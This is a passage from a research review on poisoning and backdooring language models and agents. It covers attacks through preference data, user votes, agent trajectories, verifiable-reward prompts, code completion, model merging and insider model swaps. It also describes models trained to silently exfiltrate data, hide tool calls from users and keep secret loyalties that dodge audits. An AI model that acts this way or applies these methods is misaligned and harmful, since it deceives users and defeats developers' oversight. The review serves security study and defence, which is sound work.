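The toy calculation suggests this is because poisoned instruction data raises $q$, so the assistant gives some harmful answers for the poisoned reward model to reward. Rando and Tramèr put their poisoned data into the supervised stage too, which may help explain why they succeeded at 5% where Sanderson and colleagues later failed. But Rando and Tramèr say their attack also works when that stage is clean, so the difference could come from the models or the training settings.

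Sanderson and colleagues conclude that developers who test each stage separately will underestimate the danger. That seems right for an attacker who can reach both datasets, but less so for two attackers who act independently and each poison one. When the triggers differed and the pipeline included a reward model, the instruction trigger had no measurable effect and the preference trigger had almost none.

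### Votes from ordinary users

A chatbot's users can write prompts and vote on answers, but they can't write the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could still plant false information through ratings, the route that Banerjee and Aarne describe. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model give a true statement about half the time and a false one the other half, then votes for the false one. Training on these votes can make the model more likely to give the false statement even in conversations without the attacker's prompt.

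The team simulated this on models with 7 billion parameters, usually with 200 poisoned votes among 2,000. In multiple-choice tests, the share of answers that endorsed an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. The share that endorsed false financial news rose from 34% to about 81%, and was still 73% when the team mixed 100 poisoned votes with 10,000 ordinary ones. This is consistent with the fine-tuning results on poison count.

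The effect was much weaker on open questions, which are closer to normal use. With datasets of up to 5,000 votes, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the models reverted to the truth about the invented animal and the financial news. Even 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000 produced the false claims in only 16% of answers. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of answers in the standard setup. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model toward something it already does than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

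The risk to commercial chatbots depends on how companies use votes. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI as one company that updates its models with user feedback, but they couldn't test any company's safeguards. Two hundred votes from one account on one unusual subject should be easy to notice. Spreading them across many accounts would make the attack harder to spot but would take more work. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that users' jailbreak attempts can also poison the training data of a type of safety classifier that companies already use.

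### Recorded sessions that teach new agents

Developers often train an agent on recordings of another agent, the teacher, as it browses websites or uses software tools. Each recording lists what the teacher saw and what it did next. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025, later revised), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues poisoned such recordings in two ways, aiming to make the trained agent send the user's private information to the attacker's server.

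In the direct attack, the attacker supplies some of the recordings. The team fine-tuned open-weight models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for customer service at a shop and for general web browsing.

| Job | Clean training data | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 4,000 sessions | 40 | 0% |
| Customer service | 4,000 sessions | 80 | 1.0% |
| Customer service | 4,000 sessions | 100 | 97.1% |
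| Web browsing | 45,000 single steps | 454 | 99.1% |

The jump came between 80 and 100, but the exact threshold probably depends on the setup. In web browsing, the lowest number that had any effect was 225. The poisoned agents did their ordinary work about as well as clean ones. In customer service, 200 poisoned sessions worked as well on a model with 32 billion parameters as on one with 7 billion. Later reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks raised ordinary task success from 35% to 45% but left the attack success rate above 99%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, which an agent can do while leaking data.

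The other attack doesn't require access to the dataset. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and the teacher obeys them while the developer is recording. The recording then shows a competent agent leaking data as though that were part of the job, and the new agent learns to do the same. The team corrupted 5% of the customer service sessions and 2.3% of the web data. In the web experiment, another language model also filtered the recordings, keeping only sessions that made sense for their stated goals. The new agents leaked data in 100% of customer service tests and about 92% of web tests.

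These tests used the same hidden instructions that had worked on the teacher, so they partly measured prompt injection. Before the poisoned training, the instructions already worked 17% of the time in customer service and 41% in web browsing. The training made an existing attack much more reliable, which is a smaller achievement than planting a new behavior behind an innocent-looking trigger. The attack also fails if the teacher doesn't follow the instructions. The researchers chose how much of the environment to corrupt, whereas a real attacker would have to control pages or tools that the teacher uses.

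### When a program does the scoring

Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker uses no preference labels, so Sanderson and colleagues argue that it is essentially immune to preference poisoning. An attacker can still poison the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added about 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or coding. Each prompt combined a checkable problem with a harmful request, arranged so that a model refusing the request usually left the problem unanswered. The checker scored only the answer to the problem, so it rewarded compliance and penalized refusal even though nobody had tampered with it.

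Across five models, the share of harmful requests that succeeded with the trigger rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. Behavior without the trigger hardly changed. The number of poisoned prompts again mattered more than the size of the clean dataset. Of the methods compared, supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 examples for a similar effect. Poisoning through human feedback was the hardest, which fits Rando and Tramèr's result.

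The trigger is a weak point because it consists of lengthy instructions, which Guo and colleagues admit are easier to detect than a short phrase. Harmful requests would also look out of place in a set of mathematics problems.

An attacker who supplies the whole training environment can reward harmful behavior directly. *Bait* (2026) considers this risk for companies that offer reinforcement learning as a service, where the customer provides both the tasks and the scores. The immediate damage is to the malicious customer's own version of the model, but a developer who bought environments for its main model would be trusting the seller much as these companies trust their customers.

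### How private the data really is

Banerjee and Aarne's view that poisoning this stage mostly requires insider access is strongest for attacks that edit a finished dataset. An attacker can vote on answers or plant text on a website without such access, and one who uploads a public dataset needs only for the developer to choose it. If a developer copied Olmo 3's recipe, 200 poisoned prompts would be about 0.2% of its reinforcement learning set. Matching Rando and Tramèr's 5% poisoning rate would take 10,000 poisoned preference pairs, and a dishonest annotator could not supply them, because models generated Olmo's pairs.

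Privacy still makes attacks harder for outsiders, who can't see the details of the system they are targeting. Boisvert and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which actions an agent can take and how it writes them, since training on commands in the wrong format would be useless. A user who votes for false answers may not know whether the company trains on votes at all. Graf and colleagues measured the odds that comments on web pages would get through data selection, but nobody has done the same for a closed laboratory's post-training data. Until someone does, the small numbers of examples in these experiments are better evidence of what an infiltrated contractor or data supplier could do than of what an outsider could.

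## Models that write insecure or malicious code

Planted code does harm when somebody runs it, without having to persuade a reader as a planted opinion does. A coding agent usually runs the code it writes. Programmers also tend to check whether new code works, but that check can miss an insecure login page, because it works as well as a secure one.

Coding models learn much of what they do from public repositories, which anyone can add to. These repositories already contain many accidental security flaws, so a model can write insecure code before any attack, and an attacker only has to change when it does so. That may be why Hillel and colleagues could use users' votes to teach a chatbot to write insecure code, but couldn't teach it most of their false facts. Because accidental flaws are common, anyone who finds a planted one will probably take it for an ordinary bug.

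### From autocomplete to coding style

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on tools that suggest code as a programmer types. The attacks target choices among a few options, one of which is unsafe. For example, the encryption mode ECB is unsafe because it turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext, so patterns in the data stay visible. The researchers took real code, swapped in the unsafe option and either added the files to the training corpus or fine-tuned the trained tool on them. The tool's confidence in the unsafe suggestion typically rose from 0–20% to 30–100%.

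They could also target a single project. They looked for names and comments that recur in that project's files but rarely appear elsewhere, and paired them with the unsafe option. Other poisoned files paired ordinary code with the safe option, so the tool learned to distinguish the project's code from other code. The project's programmers then triggered the attack when they opened their files.

These poisoned files contained the insecure code itself, so a developer could find them by running a security scanner over the training data. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2024) got around this in *TrojanPuzzle*. In the simpler of their two attacks, they put the insecure code in the comments that document a program. Scanners ignore comments because computers don't execute them, but a language model still learns from them.

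The other attack, which gave the paper its name, also leaves out the most suspicious part of the code. Suppose an attacker wants a model to write "open the red door", and the developer deletes every training file that contains "red". The attacker writes one file in which a note mentions "blue" and the code opens the blue door, another that does the same with "green", and so on. The model learns to copy the color from the note into the code. When a programmer's file has a note that mentions "red", the model writes "open the red door", even though it never saw that phrase in training.

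In early results from January 2023, the training data included 160 poisoned files among 80,000. After one pass through the data, about 30% of the model's suggestions contained a common web vulnerability when the poisoned files showed the flaw openly, 19% when the flaw was in comments, and 4% when its suspicious part was left out. After three passes, the last figure rose to 21%.

*TrojanPuzzle* hides the flaw only from people who inspect the training data. The finished model still writes the insecure line in full, and a scanner can flag it. To get around this, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, used a language model to rewrite the flaws, keeping them functional, until detection tools missed them in both the poisoned files and the model's suggestions.

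Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, consider it unrealistic to assume that an outsider can slip special trigger words into a programmer's prompts, or that the programmer will happen to type them. They instead used the programmer's formatting style, which many editors apply automatically, as the trigger. Their poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time and did normal work almost as well as before. Neither safety instructions in the prompt nor protective fine-tuning stopped the attack.

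A trigger as common as a formatting style can reach many victims, but it will probably also turn up in testing, a drawback Banerjee saw in his 2028 scenario. Testers are less likely to come across the project-specific names that Schuster and colleagues used.

### Altering a downloaded model in an afternoon

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works with the code-scanning company Semgrep, altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. She described the experiment on X, and *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?"; Antipov, 2026) summarized it. She first ran a harmless test of whether fine-tuning could change the model's coding style. The model quickly picked up the new style and kept using it even when she explicitly told it to go back to the old one.

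She then fine-tuned it on ten examples of insecure code. According to Antipov, the model then regularly produced code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine, including for requests in subject areas that the examples hadn't covered. Larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones, which agrees with most of what Bowen and colleagues found.

Ten examples is very few. Bowen and colleagues found that 100 weren't enough to teach a code backdoor to most of the OpenAI models they tested, but those models had to learn a condition from examples scattered among thousands of clean ones. Antipov mentions neither a trigger nor any clean data. If the altered model wrote flawed code for everyone, that behavior was easier to learn, and a customer who scanned a few hundred lines of its output would have a good chance of noticing the flaws. He also gives no success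 rate, so the experiment is better evidence that tampering requires little data than that it is hard to detect.

In other demonstrations, a specific condition triggered the malicious behavior. Antipov describes a model made by David Kaplan of the company Origin that quietly emailed data to an outsider when it worked on drug development. slabb reports in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 backdooring a 7-billion-parameter model so that it stole credentials from inside a coding agent when it received a particular phrase.

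An attacker who can tamper with a model cheaply still has to get somebody to use the altered version. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a hostile fine-tune has a different cryptographic hash from the original release, so anyone who checks that they have the original is unaffected. But many people download modified versions on purpose.

The best-documented experiment of this kind is Mada's, described in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Mada works for AISLE, which sells AI security tools and so has some commercial interest in the threat. He fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion parameters, to repair security bugs. He also trained them to add one harmless line when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line records the word "Hacked"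 in the system's log. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model and cost about $30.

Most of the 2,500 training examples were clean, and many of these showed the same bugs in other C programs, including other operating systems. Without these clean examples, the models might have learned to add the line to any code written in C.

| Code to repair | Training examples | Test prompts | Repairs with the added line |
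|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 802, all with the line | 613 | 100% |
| Other C programs and operating systems | 787, none with it | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real production fixes | 911, none with it | 166 | 0% |

All five models scored the same, and every repair also fixed the original bug. Of the 613 kernel prompts, 463 involved four files that Mada had kept out of training, so the models weren't just remembering file names. Zero failures in 328 tests on other code is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1%, which would be noticeable over thousands of repairs.

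The test was also easier than real kernel work. The two repairs that Mada prints are to functions of a few lines, apparently invented for the test and labeled with the path of a real kernel file. The paths and the house style may have given the models most of the clues they needed. It is unclear whether the backdoor would be as exact on long files with less obvious clues, though the clean separation suggests it could handle somewhat harder cases.

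### Agents that run the attacker's command

Autocomplete tools can only suggest code, but agents can open files, call tools and run programs. An attacker can therefore have an agent take a harmful action itself instead of writing insecure code. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints for coding agents can lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker runs commands on the victim's machine. They are members of Microsoft's security research group and of its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Poisoned datasets threaten companies that train their own agents, while poisoned checkpoints threaten anyone who downloads them.

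Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described an attack that needs no poisoned data. Editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to insert a short payload and turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The researchers also found that leading AI agents could spot the unusual edits.

*SilentCall* (2026) shows most clearly how an agent learns not to mention what it has done. Its poisoned examples are ordinary conversations with one added tool call, which uploads something to the attacker. The researchers left the agent's original reply to the user unchanged, so it doesn't mention the added call. A model trained on these examples learns to leave the call out of its replies too, without being rewarded for concealment. Fine-tuning alone made the attack reliable and quiet. The researchers also tried a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for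 making the malicious call exactly once when the trigger was present, and gave it nothing if it made the call at any other time.

An attack on an agent, unlike one on a chatbot, can fail because the malicious command contains a mistake and doesn't run. *Kerkoporta* (2026) therefore measures separately how often a backdoored model issues the malicious call and how often the attack then works. It tests models with 4 and 9 billion parameters inside Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that let a language model work on a user's files. Malformed commands were a minor problem for Hu and colleagues' command-line agents. An AI judge found that 98.5% of the malicious commands set off by the ordinary trigger would have run.

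### One fixed command or a flaw for each codebase

The additions these models learned vary in difficulty. The easiest is a fixed addition, such as Mada's log line or the upload in *SilentCall*, because the model only has to recognize when to insert it and then reproduce it. A flaw tailored to the codebase is the hardest to add. The model would have to understand, for example, how a particular program checks permissions, find a place where a small omission gives an outsider access, and make the omission look like part of a reasonable change.

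Researchers have shown many times that models can be made to insert fixed additions into code, with success rates of up to 100%. Paxton-Fear's model, the models in *Poison with Style* and the coding models in *Sleeper Agents* go further, writing a familiar kind of flaw and fitting it to the task at hand. None of these experiments shows a model studying a large codebase and designing a new weakness for it. Mada writes that an attacker could train a model to insert complex vulnerabilities that are hard to identify, but his experiment tests only the log line.

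Moving from a model that inserts a fixed log line to one that tailors a flaw to each program may not be a large step. Coding models are now good at finding and repairing subtle vulnerabilities, and a model that can do this has most of the knowledge it would need to create them. An attacker would then need to teach it only the disposition to do so. But that training is harder to check. The attacker can count log lines automatically, whereas someone has to establish that each tailored flaw is real, that the attacker can exploit it and that the program still works.

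The attacker also has to find a tailored flaw before using it. If a model hides a different weakness in each of a thousand private codebases, the attacker may not know what the weaknesses are or which companies have them. A fixed command avoids this problem because it can send data back to the attacker's server.

A fixed command can also deliver a tailored attack. In Hu and colleagues' design, the attacker can rewrite the downloaded program at any time without touching the model again. Once the program is running, the attacker (or another AI model working for the attacker) can examine the victim's system and decide what to do there. An attacker who wants access to many machines therefore doesn't need the harder kind of backdoor, which inserts tailored flaws. That kind would suit a patient attacker whose target blocks unknown connections.

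### Whether review and scanners would catch it

Companies already have reason to check AI-written code, because even a model that nobody has tampered with makes security mistakes. The same checks would probably catch much of the planted insecure or malicious code that researchers have demonstrated. Common scanners flag ECB and outdated encryption protocols, and a kernel maintainer who reads a patch line by line would be unlikely to accept one that logs the word "Hacked". Mada argues that a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is fixed would approve that patch, but he didn't test this with any reviewers.

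The argument is weaker for disguised flaws. Yan and colleagues designed theirs to get past detection tools. Scanners are also much better at recognizing a dangerous function than at noticing a missing permission check, because which checks a program needs depends on what it is for.

Code review doesn't protect against an agent's own actions. By the time anyone reads the patch, the agent has already run its commands, and a malicious command may leave no trace in the code. The useful defenses limit what the agent can reach. If a company allows its agents to contact only a short list of addresses, a command that fetches a script from a server not on the list will fail, even if the model issues it every time.

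People who think review is inadequate usually add that models now write far more code than anyone can read closely. This is plausible, and the gap seems likely to grow as agents take on longer jobs. But none of these experiments measured how often busy reviewers miss a planted flaw, so it is hard to say how much the volume of code helps an attacker.

The more code the model writes, the more chances the attacker has both to succeed and to be exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that the model adds a flaw to every change in the target codebase and that reviewers catch nine flaws in ten. After 22 changes, there is a 90% chance that at least one flaw has got through, but there is a 99% chance that reviewers caught one within the first two changes.

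If the model inserts the same flawed line every time, a company that finds one copy can search all its code for the rest. Tailored flaws share no text, so such a search would miss them, and a reviewer who finds one will most likely fix it, assume it was an ordinary mistake and keep using the model. An attacker could also make the model insert flaws only occasionally, which would slow the attack but give reviewers even less of a pattern to notice.

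Companies can have another AI model review the code, which removes the limit on how much code can be reviewed. This should work best when the reviewing model comes from a different developer, since two unrelated models are unlikely to contain the same backdoor. A poisoned model that reviews its own changes might approve them all.

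## Whether planted behavior passes from open-weight models to their derivatives

Two models from different companies may be less independent than they look, because many companies start from the same few open-weight models. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, quotes an August 2026 count by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The site held 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models. People were adding 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months. Alibaba's count of derivatives may be higher because it includes other sites. Downloads overstate the number of users, since an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times.

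A derivative may be a fine-tuned version of a model, a compressed copy that runs on a cheaper computer, or a merger of several models, and other people may build on it in turn. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two steps away from the original. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed and ready-to-tune form. Anyone who builds on one of its copies has to trust Unsloth as well as the original developer.

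An attacker who corrupted a popular base model, or a popular copy of one, could therefore reach thousands of derivatives. Tampering with a model is cheap, as Paxton-Fear's experiment showed, but a newly uploaded model will probably reach few people. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half the models on its site have fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads.

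### Why fine-tuning can miss a backdoor

Like safety training, fine-tuning can miss a backdoor because its examples lack the trigger. How much it misses depends on how far ordinary inputs resemble the trigger. Each layer of a model multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a grid of weights $W$. Suppose that a trigger adds an extra component $t$ to the input, so that $Wt$ is the layer's contribution to the backdoor. In its simplest form, fine-tuning on clean examples changes the weights by

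$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i g_i x_i^{\top},$$

where $x_i$ is the layer's input on example $i$, $g_i$ is the error signal for that example and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The layer's contribution to the backdoor then changes by

$$\Delta W\,t = -\eta \sum_i g_i\,(x_i \cdot t).$$

The product $x_i \cdot t$ measures how much a clean input overlaps with the trigger. If it is zero for every example, training does not change $Wt$, the layer's response to the trigger. If every clean input overlaps with the trigger 2% as much as with ordinary text, training that shifts the layer's response to ordinary text by 1 unit shifts its response to the trigger by 0.02 units.

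In a real network, other layers change too and may stop passing the signal on. Longer training, a higher learning rate or clean data that resembles the trigger should make this more likely.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, attacked BERT, a small Google model that companies fine-tuned to classify text. They chose rare words as triggers because fine-tuning barely changes the weights that represent a word if the word hardly appears in the data. They also steered the poisoned weights away from settings that clean training would tend to undo. After clean fine-tuning on movie reviews, the classifier labeled every negative review containing the triggers as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. The attack worked just as well when the team prepared it on a different set of reviews from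 the victim's.

The attack was less successful against a spam filter, where it flipped only about 60% of verdicts without harming normal performance. Kurita and colleagues suspect the spam was too obvious. Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 in the movie-review test cut the attack's success rate to 65% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points. The backdoor's location may also matter. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes fine-tuning as removing backdoors in a model's upper layers but not those in its first layers.

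### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can update every weight, so it should have a better chance of removing a backdoor than methods that leave the original weights unchanged. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) tested full fine-tuning on a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by particular words. When the input was long enough, the model revealed its system prompt, the private instructions that a company gives it. The team planted this behavior with coding data, then fine-tuned the model on clean data to sort news articles by topic. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40%. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a customer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

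The drop to 40% may not be typical of backdoors triggered by words, because some of the news articles in the clean data were presumably long enough to meet the length condition and so directly contradicted the backdoor.

Boisvert and colleagues found that planted behavior persisted much more strongly in agents. They trained models to leak users' data, then fine-tuned them on clean examples. In customer service, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples, most of which showed general tool use. In web browsing, they fine-tuned on the original dataset with the poison removed, and the attack still worked 100% of the time. The clean training did have an effect, since the agents at first got better at their ordinary work.

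These backdoors were very strong. Half of the original customer service data and a quarter of the web data were poisoned, although a few percent had been enough to plant the behavior. Someone who publishes weights could realistically poison this much, since they control the whole training run. But Zhan and colleagues' backdoors in coding models mostly faded under clean fine-tuning, and the ones that started out strongest lasted best. A customer who fine-tunes a suspect model can't assume that the backdoor has survived or faded without knowing how strong it was at the start.

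### Adapters and compression

Many people can't afford to update every weight. Low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin grids that share a small dimension, the rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, the correction has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Training leaves the planted weights unchanged. The correction could still cancel their effect, but clean examples that don't overlap with the trigger don't train it to do so. A backdoor will therefore probably survive this kind of training at least as well as it survives light full fine-tuning, though this is inferred, not measured.

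Adapters can also carry a backdoor themselves. Wen and colleagues planted the length trigger through LoRA at three ranks, and it worked 100% of the time, slightly better than with full fine-tuning. An attacker could publish only the adapter, a small file that people add to a base model they already trust. Checking that the base model is genuine wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

The usual way to compress a model is quantization, which rounds each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4. If a group of weights runs from −1 to 1, 8 bits allow 255 evenly spaced values, and no weight moves by more than about 0.004. With 4 bits and 15 values, a weight can move by about 0.07. Because the rounding doesn't depend on what the weights do, a compressed copy that keeps its ordinary abilities will probably keep a well-established backdoor too. But a model whose behavior depends on very precise weights could change a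 great deal.

### Merging models, and a backdoor that waits for it

Merging combines the abilities of several models without further training. The developer takes models fine-tuned from the same base $\theta_0$, subtracts the base from each to get the differences $\tau_i$, and adds the differences back together:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i.$$

The factor $\lambda$ scales each difference. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat a poisoned model's difference as the sum of a useful part and a backdoor part, so merging passes on both. They add that the backdoor part is hard to subtract without damaging the useful part.

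Merging can weaken a backdoor, depending on the method. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, adapted an earlier attack to make a Llama model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack worked on 91% of these requests. When they merged the model with two clean ones, the success rate fell to 5% with one merging method and 7% with another, but was 92% with a third.

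The researchers' main experiment tested a backdoor that stays inactive until somebody merges the model with another. They planted it in three open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Before merging, each model refused all 120 harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. After being merged with one or two clean models, it complied with 86–96% of the requests that contained the trigger and at most 18% of those that didn't. When an AI judge counted only answers with harmful content, the success rate with the trigger was 72–86%. The attacker didn't need to know in advance which models or merging method the victim would use.

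The model refuses harmful requests containing the trigger as long as its weights stay within a certain region of weight space. If merging moves the weights by a distance of at most $\rho$, a model that is inside this region and more than $\rho$ from its edge will still refuse after any merge. The attacker therefore needs a model that is inside the region but very close to its edge. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, so Chen and colleagues simulated merges during training to find it.

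Anyone who checks models only when downloading them can miss the planted behavior, because even a tester who knew the trigger would see only refusals from the published models. One detector that Chen and colleagues tried did little better than chance at telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones in the published models, but scored above 94% on the merged ones. A clean result applies only to the exact weights tested, so a developer who changes them needs to test again. A digital signature can confirm who released the weights, but it offers little protection when the publisher is the attacker.

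Other changes can also activate a dormant backdoor. Compressing the Llama version to 8 bits made it comply with 92% of harmful requests with the trigger and 73% without it, so ordinary safety tests would probably have exposed the problem. Fine-tuning the Qwen version on just 200 safety examples activated the backdoor instead of removing it, and the backdoor then worked 96% of the time. The same safety training on the merged Qwen model reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 3% and 25%. Fine-tuning the Llama version on 1,000 general instruction examples at a lower learning rate left its backdoor dormant.

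The attack lowered the Llama model's score on a coding test from 69% to 60%, which might put off some users. But the poisoned model had a perfect score on a safety test, and adding it to a merger of clean models raised the combined model's safety score from 74% to 83%, so a developer looking for a safer model could easily mistake it for an improvement.

### How much merging dilutes it

The results so far mostly come from merges that add each model's difference from the base model at or near full strength. Averaging the models instead gives each one less influence as more are added. Chen and colleagues tested this with the Qwen version.

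| Models averaged, including the poisoned one | Share given to each | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 33% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 17% | 0% |
| 7 | 14% | 0% |

Averaging four or more models is therefore a fairly good defense against this particular attack. But it also dilutes each model's strengths, so developers have a reason to add the differences at full strength instead. At full strength, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time in mergers of up to seven models. But even without the trigger, the merged model complied with 24% of harmful requests when six models were merged and 93% when seven were. A developer who ran any safety test on those two mergers would have rejected them. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could strengthen the backdoor to withstand averaging, but they haven't tried it.

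### Distillation into another model

When a developer distills one model into another, the student gets none of the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can pass to it only through the teacher's answers. If the developer's prompts never contain the trigger, the answers won't show the planted behavior and the student can't learn it. A bias that needs no trigger will appear in the answers whenever a prompt raises the subject of the bias, so the student can learn it.

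A backdoor with a common trigger may pass through distillation. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 answers from a teacher with a backdoor triggered by a company's name, and one prompt in 2,000 mentions that company. If the backdoor works every time, the student trains on 50 poisoned examples. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, about 34 were enough to implant a backdoor with a dataset of that size. A meaningless trigger string would probably appear in none of the prompts. Backdoors with rare triggers, which are the hardest to remove by fine-tuning, are therefore also the least likely to pass through distillation.

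In the closest experiment, Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that made a teacher model leak data, and its student learned to do the same. This shows that students can copy a teacher's bad actions, but the teacher had no backdoor, so the experiment did not measure how often a backdoor would produce such actions in a normal set of prompts.

### From test models to widely used ones

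Most of these persistence tests used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, or smaller ones. That is fairly close to common use, since The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads. Many of these are presumably classifiers and search tools, so the 2020 attack on BERT may still be relevant. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August, so a flaw in a popular older model could keep spreading for years.

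The evidence is less clear for the largest open-weight models. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned customer service sessions, the attack worked only 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters, about half as often as on larger ones. But this measured how well the models learned the behavior, and the team tested whether clean training removes it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues' larger models lost more of a planted brand preference than their small ones, which is some reason to expect less persistence. But retraining a very large model is expensive, so most customers will change it only lightly, and a strong backdoor with a rare trigger would probably survive that. It is much less certain that the silent kind would still activate on merging, because that depends on how close the attacker can place a far larger model to the edge of safe behavior.

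## Insiders and intruders in the training pipeline

An employee of a large developer, or an intruder with an employee's credentials, can tamper with a model that millions of people will use anyway, whereas an outsider who uploads a tampered model has to hope that people will download it. This access also removes most of the obstacles that outsiders face.

### What access adds

An attacker who knows how the filters work can plant far less poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An outsider who needs 250 documents to get past it would have to plant about 250,000, not far from the 190,000 attempts that Graf and colleagues' figures imply for web comments. An employee who can test drafts against the filter would need to plant little more than 250.

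Insiders can also add the poison late, when little training remains to undo it. But in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), Banerjee notes that companies keep updating models after release, so an attacker can't be sure which dataset is the last. Someone who acts in month nine of a year-long run needs the planted behavior to survive three more months of training. Banerjee thinks the attacker would also have to train the model to resist later changes, for instance by hiding the planted behavior when it detects a likely attempt to remove it.

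Feedback on whether an attack works may help an insider more than either of these. An insider with a copy of a checkpoint can fine-tune it in private, try the trigger, run the company's own safety tests on the result, and start again if the model fails them.

A copy of the company's model also helps an attacker make poisoned data that looks harmless. Banerjee describes experiments in which researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. This worked only when both models came from the same base model, which outsiders usually can't get from a closed company. That advantage may not last. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* reports that a later method, Phantom Transfer, passed on a preference between unrelated models.

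### Replacing the model instead of poisoning it

In a model swap, the attacker replaces the company's model with a bad one trained elsewhere, so they don't need to poison the company's data. The company's audits then cover a model that nobody is using. Davidson (2026), in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, thinks this is probably the easiest way to get a disloyal model into wide use if companies don't reliably prevent it. He suspects they currently don't, though he gives no evidence about any particular company.

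Cruder changes to the weights are easier to notice. Setting some of them to zero leaves an obvious pattern of zeros. Adding random noise makes the model worse at nearly everything. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss near the end of training is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\epsilon)] \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up how sharply the loss curves as each weight changes. Small increases across billions of weights add up. Developers routinely save checkpoints and record the loss at each one, so a sudden jump would stand out to anyone who compared them. Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if companies in a hurry skip the comparison.

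A substituted model may not show a jump, because the attacker can train it to behave normally on ordinary inputs. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly favor a politician and penalized them for diverging from the original model on everyday chats. The three main models diverged from the original by at most 0.0043 nats per token, which would raise perplexity by less than half a percent on text like the original model's output.

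Comparing cryptographic hashes would reveal even a change this small, unless the attacker can also replace the reference hash. But this works only for finished weights, because during training the weights change at every step and, as Banerjee and Aarne note, there is no stable hash to compare them with.

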